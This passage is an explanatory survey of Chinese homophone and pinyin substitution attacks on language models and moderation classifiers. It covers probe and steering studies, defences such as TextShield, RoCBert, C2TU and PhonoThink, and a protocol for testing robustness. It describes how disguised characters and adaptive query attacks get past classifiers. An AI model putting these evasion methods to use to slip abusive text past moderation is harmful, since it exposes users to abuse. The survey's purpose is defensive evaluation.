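A third set used characters with more than one reading. 长 is read zhǎng in 生长 ("grow") and cháng in 长江 (the Yangtze), and the model had to choose the character that sounds like the 长 in 生长. Qwen2.5-32B rejected 弃 (qì), which matches neither reading, 95.5% of the time. When the distractor was 常 (cháng), which matches the other reading, it scored 50.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 59.0%. The larger models apparently encode which readings a character has but don't select the one the word requires. This could also hinder recovery of 差, since a model may not select chà even when the sentence requires it.

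### Word frequency and phonetic distance

Part of the base models' difficulty comes from the way Ji and colleagues scored them. A base model can't reliably answer a multiple-choice question, so they calculated how probable it found each statement s:

log P(s) = Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the statement's tokens. The answer counted as correct if the true statement had the higher total. A common character can raise the total whatever it sounds like, so a false statement with a common distractor may win.

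Ji and colleagues estimated how often 摆 appears with the distractor and with the true homophone, and took the difference on a logarithmic scale. For Qwen2.5-7B, a shift of one standard deviation in the distractor's favour was associated with a 20-point drop in accuracy. Frequency doesn't explain all of the variation in accuracy, which still ranged from 57.5% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 77.5% for the largest when the two combinations were about equally frequent.

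The models also found it easier to reject distractors that sound very different. Ji and colleagues measured this with an adapted version of DIMSIM, a formula for the distance between two Mandarin syllables. Apart from a special rule for some near-homophones, it amounts to

distance = distance between initials + distance between finals + 3 × difference in tone number.

The phonetic distance between the syllables àn and án is 6, while the distance between àn and dǎo is 40.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by about five points when distractors were one standard deviation further from the correct answer, a quarter of the effect of frequency. Most of this increase came from which features differed. When Ji and colleagues compared only distractors of the same type, the effect of distance shrank to about a third of its size.

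The tone part of the formula is crude because it treats tone numbers as quantities, when they are only labels. It counts the first and fourth tones as three times as far apart as the first and second, regardless of how they sound. But a measure that ignores tone showed the same trend, so the result doesn't depend on how the formula handles tone.

Unlike the base models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Omni-7B answered multiple-choice questions, so their lead reflects the question format as well as any better knowledge of pronunciation.

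### Reading sound from internal states

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to predict something about a character, such as its tone, from the vector that one of the model's layers produces for it. For a vector h, the probe calculates a score for each possible tone k,

score(k) = w(k)·h + b(k),

and chooses the tone with the highest score. Researchers train only the probe's weights w(k) and constants b(k), leaving the model as it is.

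A probe with enough weights can learn arbitrary labels by heart. Ji and colleagues therefore tested each probe on characters that it had not trained on, and repeated the training with the labels shuffled among the characters. They report the difference as selectivity:

selectivity = F1 with true labels − F1 with shuffled labels.

F1 is macro-F1, as for the offensive posts, but averaged here over all initials, finals or tones. The probes covered 2,300 common characters that have only one pronunciation.

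| Feature | Possible labels | Best F1, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Best F1, Qwen2.5-7B | Reported selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 22 | 0.258 | 0.736 | 0.708 |
| Final | 31 | 0.169 | 0.667 | 0.708 |
| Tone | 4 | 0.487 | 0.695 | 0.482 |

The 22 initials include "none". The selectivity given for finals is higher than 0.667, so the two figures can't come from the same probe, because selectivity is calculated from the probe's score and can't exceed it. The selectivity for finals is also identical to the one for initials, so it may be a copying error. Tone has the lowest selectivity partly because there are only four tones, and with so few labels a probe scores higher even when they are shuffled.

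The probes could predict tone well from the vector that enters the first layer, before the model has processed any context. Predictions from later layers were only modestly better. Initials and finals were harder to predict from that first vector but much easier to predict from deeper layers, especially when the prompt asked for the character's pronunciation. This may be because the model was preparing to write pinyin, which begins with the initial and often leaves out the tone.

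Probes also find information about sound in models of English. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) tested six models on 200 pairs of words that rhyme and 200 that don't. It excluded rhyming pairs with the same last three letters so that a probe couldn't rely on matching endings. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B distinguished the two groups with 79.8% accuracy, while probes on random vectors scored about 50%. Across the tests of rhyme, pronunciation and syllable count, the signal was usually strongest between 20% and 60% of the way through the layers, so a model's final answers may understate how much information about sound it encodes.

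Liao and Shi also put slashes between the letters, which forced the tokenizer to treat each letter separately. This raised the best score for Llama 3.1 8B from 79.8% to 85.1%. Unlike English tokens, which often cut across syllables, a Chinese character is nearly always one syllable. But a token such as 服务 joins two syllables, and no one appears to have measured how that affects the information encoded about each.

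### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the output. Suppose that tone varies along a direction u in the model's vectors, and that a later calculation in the model takes w·h. Moving h by an amount α along u changes the result by

w·(h + αu) − w·h = α(w·u).

If w is at right angles to u, nothing changes, even if a probe can detect the tone clearly. Training the probe makes its weights point towards u, but the model's own training may not have done the same for its weights.

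The same reasoning applies to the hotel complaint. The vectors of 岔 and 差 may well share information about their sound, but training a classifier to separate good reviews from bad ones does not require it to use that information. The classifier's score can therefore drop just as it would if the vectors held no information about sound.

Researchers use activation steering to test which information inside a model affects its output, by changing that information and observing the result. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) applied it to English vowels in Llama 3.2 1B. They first trained a probe to list the sounds in a word from its input vector. The probe was right for about 96% of words, compared with 42% for random vectors, which shows how well a probe can do with no real information. They then used the probe's weights as directions for individual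 sounds. When they subtracted the direction for the vowel of "leet" and added the one for the vowel of "let", the model's suggested rhymes shifted to the new vowel, so the model was using this information to rhyme.

Ji and colleagues applied the idea to Mandarin in Qwen2.5-7B. To turn the initial j into l, they took pairs such as 吉 (jí) and 梨 (lí), which differ only in the initial, and averaged the differences between their vectors:

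v = average of [h(l character) − h(j character)].

They then asked the model for a character with the same initial as 吉 and added a multiple of v to the vector of 吉. They measured the total probability of answers with the initial l minus that of answers with the initial j, using the most effective multiple. This difference ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when the two initials are equally likely.

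For 吉, this difference reached 0.82 at the eighth layer. Across all the changes tested, it averaged 0.52 for initials, 0.40 for finals and 0.16 for tones. In six changes of initial examined further, between 76% and 85% of the target characters not used to make v also became more probable. A list of memorised characters would not have this effect, so the vector had captured something general about the initial.

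Tone had the weakest effect even though its vectors averaged about 144 pairs each, compared with 14 for initials and 10 for finals. Stating the character's tone in the prompt raised the figure for tone to 0.25, still the lowest of the three. The tone vector may have little influence on the model, or the model may handle requests for "the same tone" badly whatever its vectors contain, and this experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

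The choice of layer mattered as well. At layer 24, the latest that Ji and colleagues tried, the model still favored the original initial, final or tone on average at every strength, presumably because it had already passed the information on to the place where it forms its answer.

Ji and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to recognise one character's tone than to compare two. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that the model reads each tone correctly 70% of the time, close to the probe's score, and that its errors fall evenly on the other three tones. It would find matching tones in 摆 and 百 with probability

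0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52,

and in 摆 and 白 with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1² = 0.16.

If Qwen2.5-7B chose the pair that matched, and guessed when both or neither did, it would be right 0.5 + (0.52 − 0.16)/2 = 68% of the time. Its actual accuracy was 54.7%. The comparison makes the task harder, but the model is still well below the accuracy its vectors would allow.

### Training on audio

Probes predicted initials, finals and tones more accurately from Omni-7B, which was trained on Mandarin speech, than from Qwen2.5-7B, with the largest gain for finals. However, Omni-7B scored only 59.0% on tone-only differences. Steering was no more effective than in Qwen2.5-7B, and at the eighth layer the average for initials was lower, at 0.41 compared with 0.53.

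Audio training may not explain the clearer information either. Omni-7B's training differed in other ways, and Ji and colleagues examined only the part of the model that processes text. Some audio models also rely on spelling. When Yue and colleagues played words to Qwen3-Omni-Flash and asked which sounded most alike, the model often transcribed the recordings in its written reasoning and then compared their pinyin.

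### Whether a changed tone makes recovery harder

Language models therefore encode some information about pronunciation. Their trouble with tone is no reason to expect 查 (chá) to hide 差 better than 岔 (chà) does. To recover 差 from 查, a model has to match the two despite their difference in tone, which should be easier if it barely encodes tone.

Suppose that a model considers every character with the spelling cha and weighs each by how well it fits the sentence. It multiplies the weight by τ if the tone differs from the substitute's, where τ = 1 means that it ignores tone. Let 差 have a weight of 6, other chà characters 1 in total, chá characters 2 and chā characters 1, leaving out the substitute itself (all figures are invented). The chance of choosing 差 is then

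- 6 / (7 + 3τ) when the substitute is 岔, and
- 6τ / (2 + 8τ) when the substitute is 查.

A model that ignores tone recovers 差 60% of the time from either 岔 or 查. A model that distinguishes tones sharply (τ = 0.1) recovers it 82% of the time from 岔 but only 21% from 查. Poor tone discrimination would therefore make the original character easier to recover from a tone-changed substitute and harder to recover from a perfect homophone.

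For Phun-Bench, Yue and colleagues asked models which of four words sounded most like a given word. Models that reasoned first reached or passed human level only when the right answer differed from the given word in tone alone, as 机要 (jīyào) does from 纪要 (jìyào). Yue and colleagues think a tone difference is easy to spot once the model has written out the pinyin. But a model that ignored tone would also do well on these questions, because it would treat the two words as having the same pronunciation.

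The results of Ma and colleagues on internet spellings suggest the opposite for one model. When they swapped characters in a spelling, DeepSeek-R1 restored the original word 10 to 14 points less often if the new characters also had a different tone. With the tone change, o3-mini restored the word about four points less often when they replaced some of the characters, and no less often when they replaced all of them. This appears to be the closest test of the question so far, but the new tone only had to differ from that of the internet spelling, so it could match the tone of the intended word.

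Ma and colleagues also grouped the unaltered internet spellings by how they differ from the intended word, and concluded that a matching tone helps large models more than matching letters do. But the groups contain different words, and some spellings are probably much better known than others.

A direct test would put two newly made substitutes for the same word into the same sentence, one that keeps the original tone and one that changes it, such as 服务很岔 and 服务很查. The substitutes would have to be about equally common, because frequency strongly affected the models in PinyinBench. No published study appears to have done this.

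## Defences that use pronunciation

Language models have some information about how characters sound but often fail to use it. Defences try to make up for this, either by restoring the original characters before the text reaches a classifier or by changing what the model receives and learns. The oldest systems described here, from 2020 to 2022, protected small neural networks and models related to BERT. Their scores are out of date, but the experiments still show which parts of a defence make it effective, and newer methods reuse many of the same ideas.

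### Correcting the text first

A corrector receives an altered text x' and looks for the most probable original x. By Bayes' rule, this is the x with the highest value of

P(x) · P(x' | x),

where P(x) is how common the original text is and P(x' | x) is how often a writer would turn it into x'. Suppose that 服务很好 ("the service is good") is four times as common as 服务很差 ("the service is poor"), but that writers replace 差 (chà) with 岔 (chà) a thousand times as often as they replace 好 (hǎo) with 岔. Given 服务很岔, the corrector then prefers 差 to 好 by 250 to 1. A corrector that ignored sound would choose 好 and turn the complaint into praise.

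Ordinary spelling correctors learn from typing errors and learners' mistakes, mostly in standard prose. In *TextShield*, Li, Du and colleagues (2020) trained a corrector on deliberately disguised text. They generated two million pairs of original and altered texts for each of two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography. The alterations included homophones, pinyin, look-alike characters and split characters. The corrector, a translation network, learned to turn each altered text back into the original.

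A classifier then receives three vectors for each character in the corrected text. One reflects the contexts in which the character appears, one comes from a small picture of the character, and one reflects the contexts in which its pinyin appears. Since 岔 and 差 share the pinyin chà, they share the third vector, which may help the classifier when the corrector fails to restore 差.

Li and colleagues tested this on 2,000 abusive posts that users themselves had disguised. The table gives the share of these posts that two classifiers caught, counting posts with up to three changes. It also gives the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary posts, half of which were abusive.

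| Defence | CNN, ordinary posts | CNN, disguised posts | LSTM, ordinary posts | LSTM, disguised posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48.0% | 86% | 34.1% |
| Pycorrector, a free spelling corrector | 84% | 50.6% | 82% | 36.4% |
| Baidu's commercial corrector | 85% | 48.5% | 83% | 35.2% |
| Sound and shape vectors | 85% | 76.0% | 84% | 62.0% |
| Trained corrector | 87% | 86.9% | 84% | 76.4% |
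| Trained corrector and vectors | 86% | 91.9% | 84% | 87.1% |

The two ready-made correctors hardly helped with disguised posts and lowered scores on ordinary ones by three or four points, because they mistook some abusive words for misspellings and "corrected" them. Pycorrector even moved the disguised posts further from their originals, raising their word error rate (insertions, deletions and replacements per word of the original) from 0.292 to 0.319.

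TextShield's own corrector lowered that rate to 0.122, removing 58% of the errors. It removed 74% on texts altered by the same program that produced its training pairs. Training on rule-generated disguises therefore carried over fairly well, but not completely, to disguises written by people.

TextShield's corrector works with any Chinese classifier without retraining. Li and colleagues say the same of TextShield as a whole, but a classifier has to train with the sound and shape vectors before it can use them. With one way of combining them, the vectors alone lowered accuracy on ordinary posts from 88% to 85%, although the paper reports a loss of less than 2%. A second way lowered it less. Li and colleagues always tested sound and shape together, so it is unknown how much sound contributes on its own.

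Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) object in *RoCBert* that correction adds a delay and that a small mistake by the corrector can affect the classifier unpredictably. In the hotel complaint, one wrong character in the corrector's output is enough to reverse the label.

### Building sound into the model

ChineseBERT, a 2021 model by Sun and colleagues, has no separate correction step. It combines each character's usual vector with information about its shape and pinyin before the first layer. Su and colleagues argue that this gives the three kinds of information equal weight in every sentence. Their model, RoCBert, adds sound and shape at a single later layer, so that the earlier layers can use the context to set the weight of each.

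RoCBert's phonetic vector for a character is the sum of the vectors for its pinyin letters. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the letters, so if the program follows the published formula exactly, 那 (nà, "that") and 案 (àn, "case") have the same phonetic vector.

The larger difference is that RoCBert also trained on altered text. For each sentence, a program altered about 15% of the characters, the highest share that left the text readable in a manual check. It favoured informative words and sometimes changed the same character twice, for example by writing it in pinyin and then replacing a letter with a digit. Training then minimised

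−log [ e^(sim(s, s')/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sim(s, sⱼ)/τ) ],

where s is the vector of the original sentence, s' that of its altered version, and sⱼ those of the sentences in the same batch. The function sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the formula separates close from distant vectors. The value falls when the altered sentence moves closer to its original and when other sentences move away. With enough such training, 服务很岔 should end up close to 服务很差 and further from 服务很好.

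Su and colleagues compared the models on a collection of Chinese reviews labelled as positive or negative. Each attack could change up to 20% of the characters. TextFooler, originally an English method, replaces important words with words of similar meaning, while Argot mixes homophones with other changes.

| Model | Unaltered | RoCBert's own alterations | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
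| BERT | 91.2% | 58.6% | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| ChineseBERT | 91.0% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 47.8% |
| RoCBert | 91.5% | 81.6% | 83.1% | 68.4% |

ChineseBERT had access to pronunciation but scored only one to three points higher than BERT on altered reviews. RoCBert scored 17 to 22 points higher than ChineseBERT. The models differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that most of the protection came from training on altered text. This fits the evidence from probes and steering, since information about sound helps a classifier only if it learns to use that information during training.

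The protection required pretraining on two terabytes of text with 64 GPUs, but Su and colleagues report no added delay and the best accuracy on unaltered text in four of five tasks.

They also report that RoCBert was the best model at detecting offensive messages from a chat service, where the users themselves had written the disguises. But about 90% of the offensive messages in this set were disguised, while the harmless ones were a random sample of ordinary messages, so a model could do well by treating odd spelling as a sign of offence.

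### Matching by sound, then checking the context

*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes C2TU, which restores disguised words without training a model. It searches the text for anything that sounds like a word on a given list, then uses a language model to discard the matches that don't fit the sentence.

For the search, C2TU builds a homophone graph that links characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tones. It also links characters whose pinyin differs only by sounds commonly confused in some regions: n and l, z and zh, c and ch, s and sh, or final n and ng. A stretch of text matches a listed word if both have the same length and each character is linked to the one in the same position.

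Suppose the list contains 差 ("poor") and 杠精 (gàngjīng, "someone who argues about everything"), and the text is 房间干净，但是服务很岔 ("the room is clean, but the service is very fork"). C2TU correctly matches 岔 with 差, but it also matches 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") with 杠精, because it ignores tone and treats gan and gang as equivalent. Ma, Yu and colleagues give this second pair as an example of a false match. If the program replaced every match, it would replace 干净 with 杠精 and lose the praise for the room.

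One-character words on the list cause the most false matches. If 差 were listed, the program would also flag 查 (chá) in 查看 ("look at") and 茶 (chá) in 喝茶 ("drink tea"). Longer words produce fewer chance matches because they have to match at every position.

In the second stage, C2TU compares how well the two wordings fit. One version of the program hides each character in turn and asks BERT how probable it is, given the rest of the sentence. For a word x with N characters, it calculates

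score(x) = (1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | the rest of the sentence),

and replaces the original wording only if the listed word scores higher. The probabilities below are invented. The third column gives their geometric mean, which ranks the wordings in the same order as the score.

| Wording | Probability of each character | Geometric mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 岔 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | Replace with 差 |
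| 差 | 0.04 | 0.04 | |
| 干净 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.6 | Keep |
| 杠精 | 0.0001 and 0.25 | 0.005 | |

C2TU makes the replacement with the largest advantage first, then recalculates the advantages of the others, because each restored word makes the context clearer. With M matches, this takes at most M(M + 1)/2 comparisons.

A second version uses a large language model. Such a model predicts each token from the ones before it, so its probability for 岔 would take no account of what follows. C2TU therefore compares the probability of the whole sentence X with that of the sentence X' containing the listed word. The comparison is equivalent because

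P(word | text before and after) = P(whole sentence) / P(text before and after),

and the denominator is the same for both wordings.

Ma, Yu and colleagues tested C2TU on posts from ToxiCloakCN, where about 260 of every 10,000 characters were disguised. Matching alone correctly restored 202 of these but also changed 1,874 characters that needed no correction, so only 9.74% of its changes were right. With the large language model as a filter, C2TU correctly restored 167 and wrongly changed 18, so 90.41% of its changes were right. The filter removed 99% of the false corrections, but also about a sixth of the correct ones.

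C2TU achieved an F1 of 70.0% for correctly restoring whole sentences, compared with 41.3% for a recent spelling corrector and 16.0% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had no word list, while C2TU's list came from the same swearwords that the program had disguised to create the test. Matching against this list alone found 92.7% of the disguised characters. A service would rarely have such a complete list, and C2TU cannot restore a word that isn't on it.

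These texts also appear to be easier than those Xiao and colleagues described. Only 2.6% of the characters in these texts were disguised, compared with about 30% in theirs, so the filter had much more intact context.

Three people checked 200 of the restored texts and found no remaining disguise in 89% of them. This figure doesn't count undisguised words that the program changed by mistake. Ma, Yu and colleagues did not pass the restored texts to a classifier, so the effect on its labels is unknown. When the newer Qwen3.5 replaced the 2023 model they used as a filter, the F1 for whole sentences fell to between 64.8% and 66.7%, but the detection of individual characters improved.

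The filter chooses the more natural wording, which is not always what the writer meant. The RedNote comment about a building sheltered from the wind reads naturally as written, so such a filter might well miss the disguised insult. Ma, Yu and colleagues also say that C2TU does not handle split characters, emoji or homophones from other languages, such as "eye" for 爱 (ài, "love").

### Training a model to work through the sound

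C2TU needs a list because it doesn't search the whole vocabulary for words that sound similar. In *PhonoThink*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do that search. The model has to find the odd word in a sentence, write its pinyin, list words that sound similar and fit the context, and choose the best one.

One example is 冰阔落喝起来真爽 ("iced cola is really refreshing"), where 阔落 (kuòluò) stands for 可乐 (kělè, "cola"). Before training, Qwen2.5-7B identified all of 冰阔落 as the odd word, although 冰 ("ice") is correct, made a mistake in the pinyin, and listed "iced cola" several times. After training, it identified only 阔落, gave its correct pinyin, listed ten different candidates and chose 可乐. Both methods lead to the right answer here, but the first would be less reliable for a less familiar word.

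The training had three parts. In the first, the model practised separate skills: converting words to pinyin, finding words that sound similar, and filling a gap in a sentence. In the second, it learned from about 2,900 worked examples of the full procedure, which a larger model had written with human guidance. The third part was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for following the format and for getting each step right.

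The table gives the share of sentences in which each model restored the intended word. The first column covers artificial substitutions, and the others cover real typing errors, speech recognition errors and internet spellings.

| Model | Artificial | Typing | Speech recognition | Internet spellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 17.0% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 20.6% |
| Separate skills only | 23.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
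| Worked examples only | 31.5% | 9.0% | 1.3% | 20.5% |
| Skills and worked examples | 60.8% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 27.7% |
| With reinforcement learning | 66.2% | 18.3% | 16.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no extra training | 71.9% | 13.2% | 28.2% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 78.6% | 48.4% | 36.6% | 59.9% |

Training the model on the skills separately improved each skill but made the model worse on all three kinds of real error. Combining the skills with worked examples helped much more than either did alone. GPT-4o had shown a similar gap between separate and combined skills in Phun-Bench.

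The gain was 49 points on artificial substitutions and 13 to 15 on real ones. Ma, Feng and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in sentence length and vocabulary. The reinforcement learning also used a fifth of each real collection, with the rest kept for testing, so part of the gain on real substitutions may come from familiarity with that kind of text.

All the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, so this kind of training needs far less computing power than pretraining RoCBert. But the trained model has to write out its reasoning for every sentence, which takes longer than producing a single label. Every test sentence contained an altered word, so the results don't show how often the model would wrongly change a correct one. The 7B model is now outdated, and newer models may need less of this help.

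### The dispute over adding pinyin to the prompt

The simplest defence is to add the pinyin of a text to the prompt. Xiao and colleagues concluded that this made every model worse at classifying ToxiCloakCN's altered posts. *Lost in Pronunciation* reports that it helped on RedNote comments and presents this as a correction of the earlier finding. But the two studies' scores differ less than their conclusions suggest.

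The table shows how adding pinyin to the text changed macro-F1 on ToxiCloakCN.

| Model | Unaltered posts, Chinese prompt | Altered posts, Chinese prompt | Unaltered posts, English prompt | Altered posts, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.033 | +0.014 | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | −0.017 | −0.028 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.001 | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0.000 | −0.020 | +0.001 | −0.004 |

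GPT-4o improved on altered posts, from 0.727 to 0.741 with the Chinese prompt and from 0.709 to 0.719 with the English one, so the statement that all models got worse is wrong. The three open models lost accuracy with Chinese prompts but hardly changed with English ones.

Unlike GPT-4o, the open models had been trained further on COLD, with pinyin in some of the prompts. The COLD posts had no added disguises, so the pinyin repeated the characters and gave the models little chance to learn that it could reveal a different meaning. This may explain why pinyin did not help them, although they are also much smaller than GPT-4o.

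*Lost in Pronunciation* tested two models without further training:

| Model | F1 without pinyin | F1 with pinyin | Offensive posts missed | Inoffensive posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.651 | 141 → 125 | 6 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.627 | 0.668 | 119 → 105 | 37 → 39 |

There were 250 posts of each kind. The standard prompt warned the models that the text might contain homophones, but the pinyin prompt did not, so a stronger hint in the wording is unlikely to explain the improvement.

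Both studies found that pinyin helped GPT-4o with disguised posts, but the evidence from ToxiCloakCN is weak on its own. Xiao and colleagues also gave the models only the pinyin, which should be the same for original and altered posts. The open models scored identically on both sets, but GPT-4o's scores differed by 0.018 with the Chinese prompt and 0.029 with the English one. Unless the conversion to pinyin produced different text, these differences reflect variation between runs, and both are larger than the 0.014 gain attributed to pinyin.

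The ToxiCloakCN results also show a cost that PCR-ToxiCN could not reveal. With Chinese prompts, pinyin reduced GPT-4o's loss from substitution from 0.069 to 0.022, which looks like a large improvement. But 0.033 of that reduction came from a lower score on unaltered posts and only 0.014 from a higher score on altered ones. If the scores averaged simply across a mixed set, pinyin would help overall only when the share p of altered posts satisfied

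0.014p > 0.033(1 − p),

or p > 70%. With English prompts, the threshold would be 23%. These are rough figures because the differences are small and macro-F1 does not average exactly in this way, but a platform where most posts contain no disguise would have little to gain from adding pinyin to every prompt.

*Lost in Pronunciation* claims that pinyin "recovers much of the lost accuracy". To calculate how much, one would need the score on the same posts in plain wording, which PCR-ToxiCN cannot provide:

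share recovered = (score with pinyin − score without) / (score in plain wording − score without).

GPT-4o caught 43.6% of the offensive posts without pinyin and 50.0% with it. If it would have caught 60% of the same posts in plain wording, adding pinyin recovered 39% of the drop in detection, but only 14% if it would have caught 90%.

### What the conversion to pinyin loses

Converting text to pinyin removes the misleading characters, but it also removes the information that distinguishes homophones. On unaltered posts, giving GPT-4o only the pinyin lowered its macro-F1 from 0.796 to 0.741 with a Chinese prompt and from 0.764 to 0.678 with an English one.

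The loss depends partly on what the model was trained on. In the news-title experiment by Si and colleagues, a small model trained entirely on pinyin scored less than one point below the model that used characters. Topics are probably easier than insults to recognise from pinyin, but training on pinyin must also have helped.

A prompt with both characters and pinyin keeps the information that pinyin alone would lose, but if a near-homophone has replaced a word, the pinyin may still spell the replacement rather than the intended word.

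Polyphonic characters cause further errors because conversion software has to choose a reading, usually from the surrounding word, and a substitution can remove that clue. In 银行 (yínháng, "bank"), the first character shows that 行 is read háng. If someone replaces 银 with its exact homophone 吟 (yín, "chant"), the software may give 行 its common reading, xíng. The result without tones, "yin xing", is also the spelling of 银杏 ("ginkgo"), so the pinyin would lead the model away from the intended word.

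C2TU accepts every reading of a character instead of choosing one, but this adds false matches. In one test post, a program had changed 女生 (nǚshēng, "girl") to 女省. Because 省 is usually read shěng but can also be read xǐng, 女省 also matched 女性 (nǚxìng, "woman"), and C2TU restored that instead. The meaning hardly changed here, but the same kind of error could matter elsewhere.

### False alarms and over-correction

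A defence that looks for hidden insults will sometimes flag innocent text. With pinyin, GPT-4o caught 16 more of the 250 offensive RedNote comments and wrongly flagged three more of the 250 inoffensive ones. False flags matter more on a platform, where most posts are inoffensive. At the same rates, among 100 offensive and 10,000 inoffensive posts, GPT-4o would catch about six more offensive posts and wrongly flag 120 more inoffensive ones.

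The difference between six and nine false alarms is too small to give a reliable rate. All the inoffensive comments contained jokes or typing errors, so ordinary posts would probably cause fewer false alarms. Even so, a defence that looks efficient on a balanced test can still create a lot of extra work for moderators.

Yang and colleagues, who altered the offensive words in ToxiCN posts, tried to improve detection by putting a small number of altered examples in the prompt or using them for fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They found that this, too, could make models "overcorrect" and label many normal Chinese texts as toxic. This may be because models learn to treat unusual spelling as a warning sign more easily than they learn to connect a substitute with the word it hides. Including harmless jokes and typing errors in the training examples might discourage this shortcut.

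Correctors can also cause false alarms. If C2TU wrongly changes a harmless word into an insult, a classifier given only the restored text cannot distinguish that insult from one the user wrote. Ma, Yu and colleagues recommend that people check every flagged text if a platform uses the method. Reviewers would need to see both the original and restored wording.

### Attacks aimed at the defended model

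An attacker who can query a defended model may find changes that the defence misses. TextShield and RoCBert are the only systems described here whose developers tested this. Li and colleagues report that TextShield withstood an "adaptive" attack and reduced the attack success rate against abuse detection by 74.5%. They ran the attack against the defended classifiers and counted the queries and altered words it needed.

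The TextShield paper also tested texts that had been altered to fool a different model. These fooled classifiers with the full TextShield defence 7% to 12% of the time, compared with 61% to 94% for classifiers protected only by one of the two ready-made spelling correctors.

However, the attack program used the same six kinds of change that were used to create the corrector's training pairs. An attacker who knew how the corrector was trained could choose a kind of change missing from those pairs. The results therefore show resistance to repeated queries, but not to an attack designed around the defence.

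The same limitation applies to RoCBert. Argot and TextFooler select words by their effect on the model's decision, so they adjust to the model they attack without using any knowledge of its training. Even without that knowledge, Argot lowered RoCBert's accuracy on reviews by 23 points. Su and colleagues let Argot change at most 20% of the characters, whereas in earlier experiments on BERT and similar models it had changed 32% to 39%. RoCBert might do considerably worse without the 20% cap, although more of the altered reviews would probably become hard to read.

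The tests of C2TU, PhonoThink and pinyin prompts all used fixed collections of text, so they did not measure how well these defences work against a person who changes a substitution after a filter catches it.

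## How to design and read a robustness test

Studies differ on how much homophone substitutions lower model performance, and much of that variation comes from how researchers built and scored their tests. In a well-designed test, only the substitution can explain a change in the scores. Readers of the results also need to know whether the test measured how often ordinary substitutions cause errors or how easily a determined attacker can cause one.

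### A protocol in nine steps

Suppose that a travel site wants to test a classifier that labels hotel reviews as positive or negative.

1. Fix the task, the labels and the prompts before making any substitutions. Labelling a review and recovering its original words are different tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Using several prompts avoids a ranking of models that depends on the wording of one.
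2. Choose between perfect, toneless and near-homophones, and report each type separately. A single "homophone" score could hide, for example, that a model copes with 岔 in place of 差 ("poor") but not with 擦.
3. Set the perturbation rate and state which words the changes affect. A program that changes 30% of the characters at random may leave 差 intact, so a model could pass without having to cope with a disguised complaint. Altering the decisive words in one version and an equal number of other characters in another shows the difference.
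4. Check each pronunciation in context. In 出差 (chūchāi, "travel on business"), a program that reads 差 as chà may write 出岔, which means "run into trouble". The classifier would then be right to see a complaint.
5. Ask readers whether the meaning and the label survive. If they don't, drop both the altered text and its original. Otherwise the test may count a correct answer to a changed text as an error.
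6. Run the model on the unaltered version of every text as well. Without this pair, the test blames the homophones for reviews that the model would have misjudged anyway.
7. Alter the positive reviews too. If the test altered only complaints, a model that treats odd spelling as a sign of a complaint would look robust.
8. Include newly made substitutions as well as familiar internet spellings, and report them separately. Search for the new strings online first, and keep them private until the test is over. A model may otherwise score well from memory.
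9. State how many queries a searching attacker may make and whether the model returns a confidence score or only a label. An attack that succeeds after ten queries is a much greater threat than one that needs thousands.

*Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) describes a related method for moderation software, in which a toxic sentence should still be classified as toxic after a change that preserves its meaning. A filter that flags everything would pass this test, which is another reason to test altered harmless texts too.

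For the ninth step, it also helps to describe the whole attack, which Liu and colleagues divide into a goal, constraints, permitted changes and a search method. Changing any of these can change the success rate.

### Whether the altered text keeps its label

The fifth step takes the most work, and researchers often replace it with an automatic filter. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) shows what such filters can miss. The study surveyed 378 readers about short English-language reviews of films and businesses, which nine attack programs had altered until a classifier mislabelled them. Each reader labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews in mixed order and never saw two versions of the same review.

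A reader check, like a model test, needs unaltered texts as a baseline. In the paper's check, readers correctly labelled 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The paper concludes that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original, but readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews. The alterations therefore account for a drop of about 17 points in reader accuracy.

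Readers correctly labelled 87.5% of the texts from one attack program but only 55.4% of those from two programs that used a language model's suggestions, barely better than guessing. The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the right label, although heavily altered texts were less clear. A low perturbation rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a text keeps its original label.

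Replacing a single word can change a text's meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked English texts, describes an attack that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". Five people labelled each of 5,581 texts from this collection. The researchers point out that preserving the label requires less than preserving the meaning. For example, if "the service is poor" became "the breakfast is poor", the review would still be negative, but the hotel would investigate the wrong problem.

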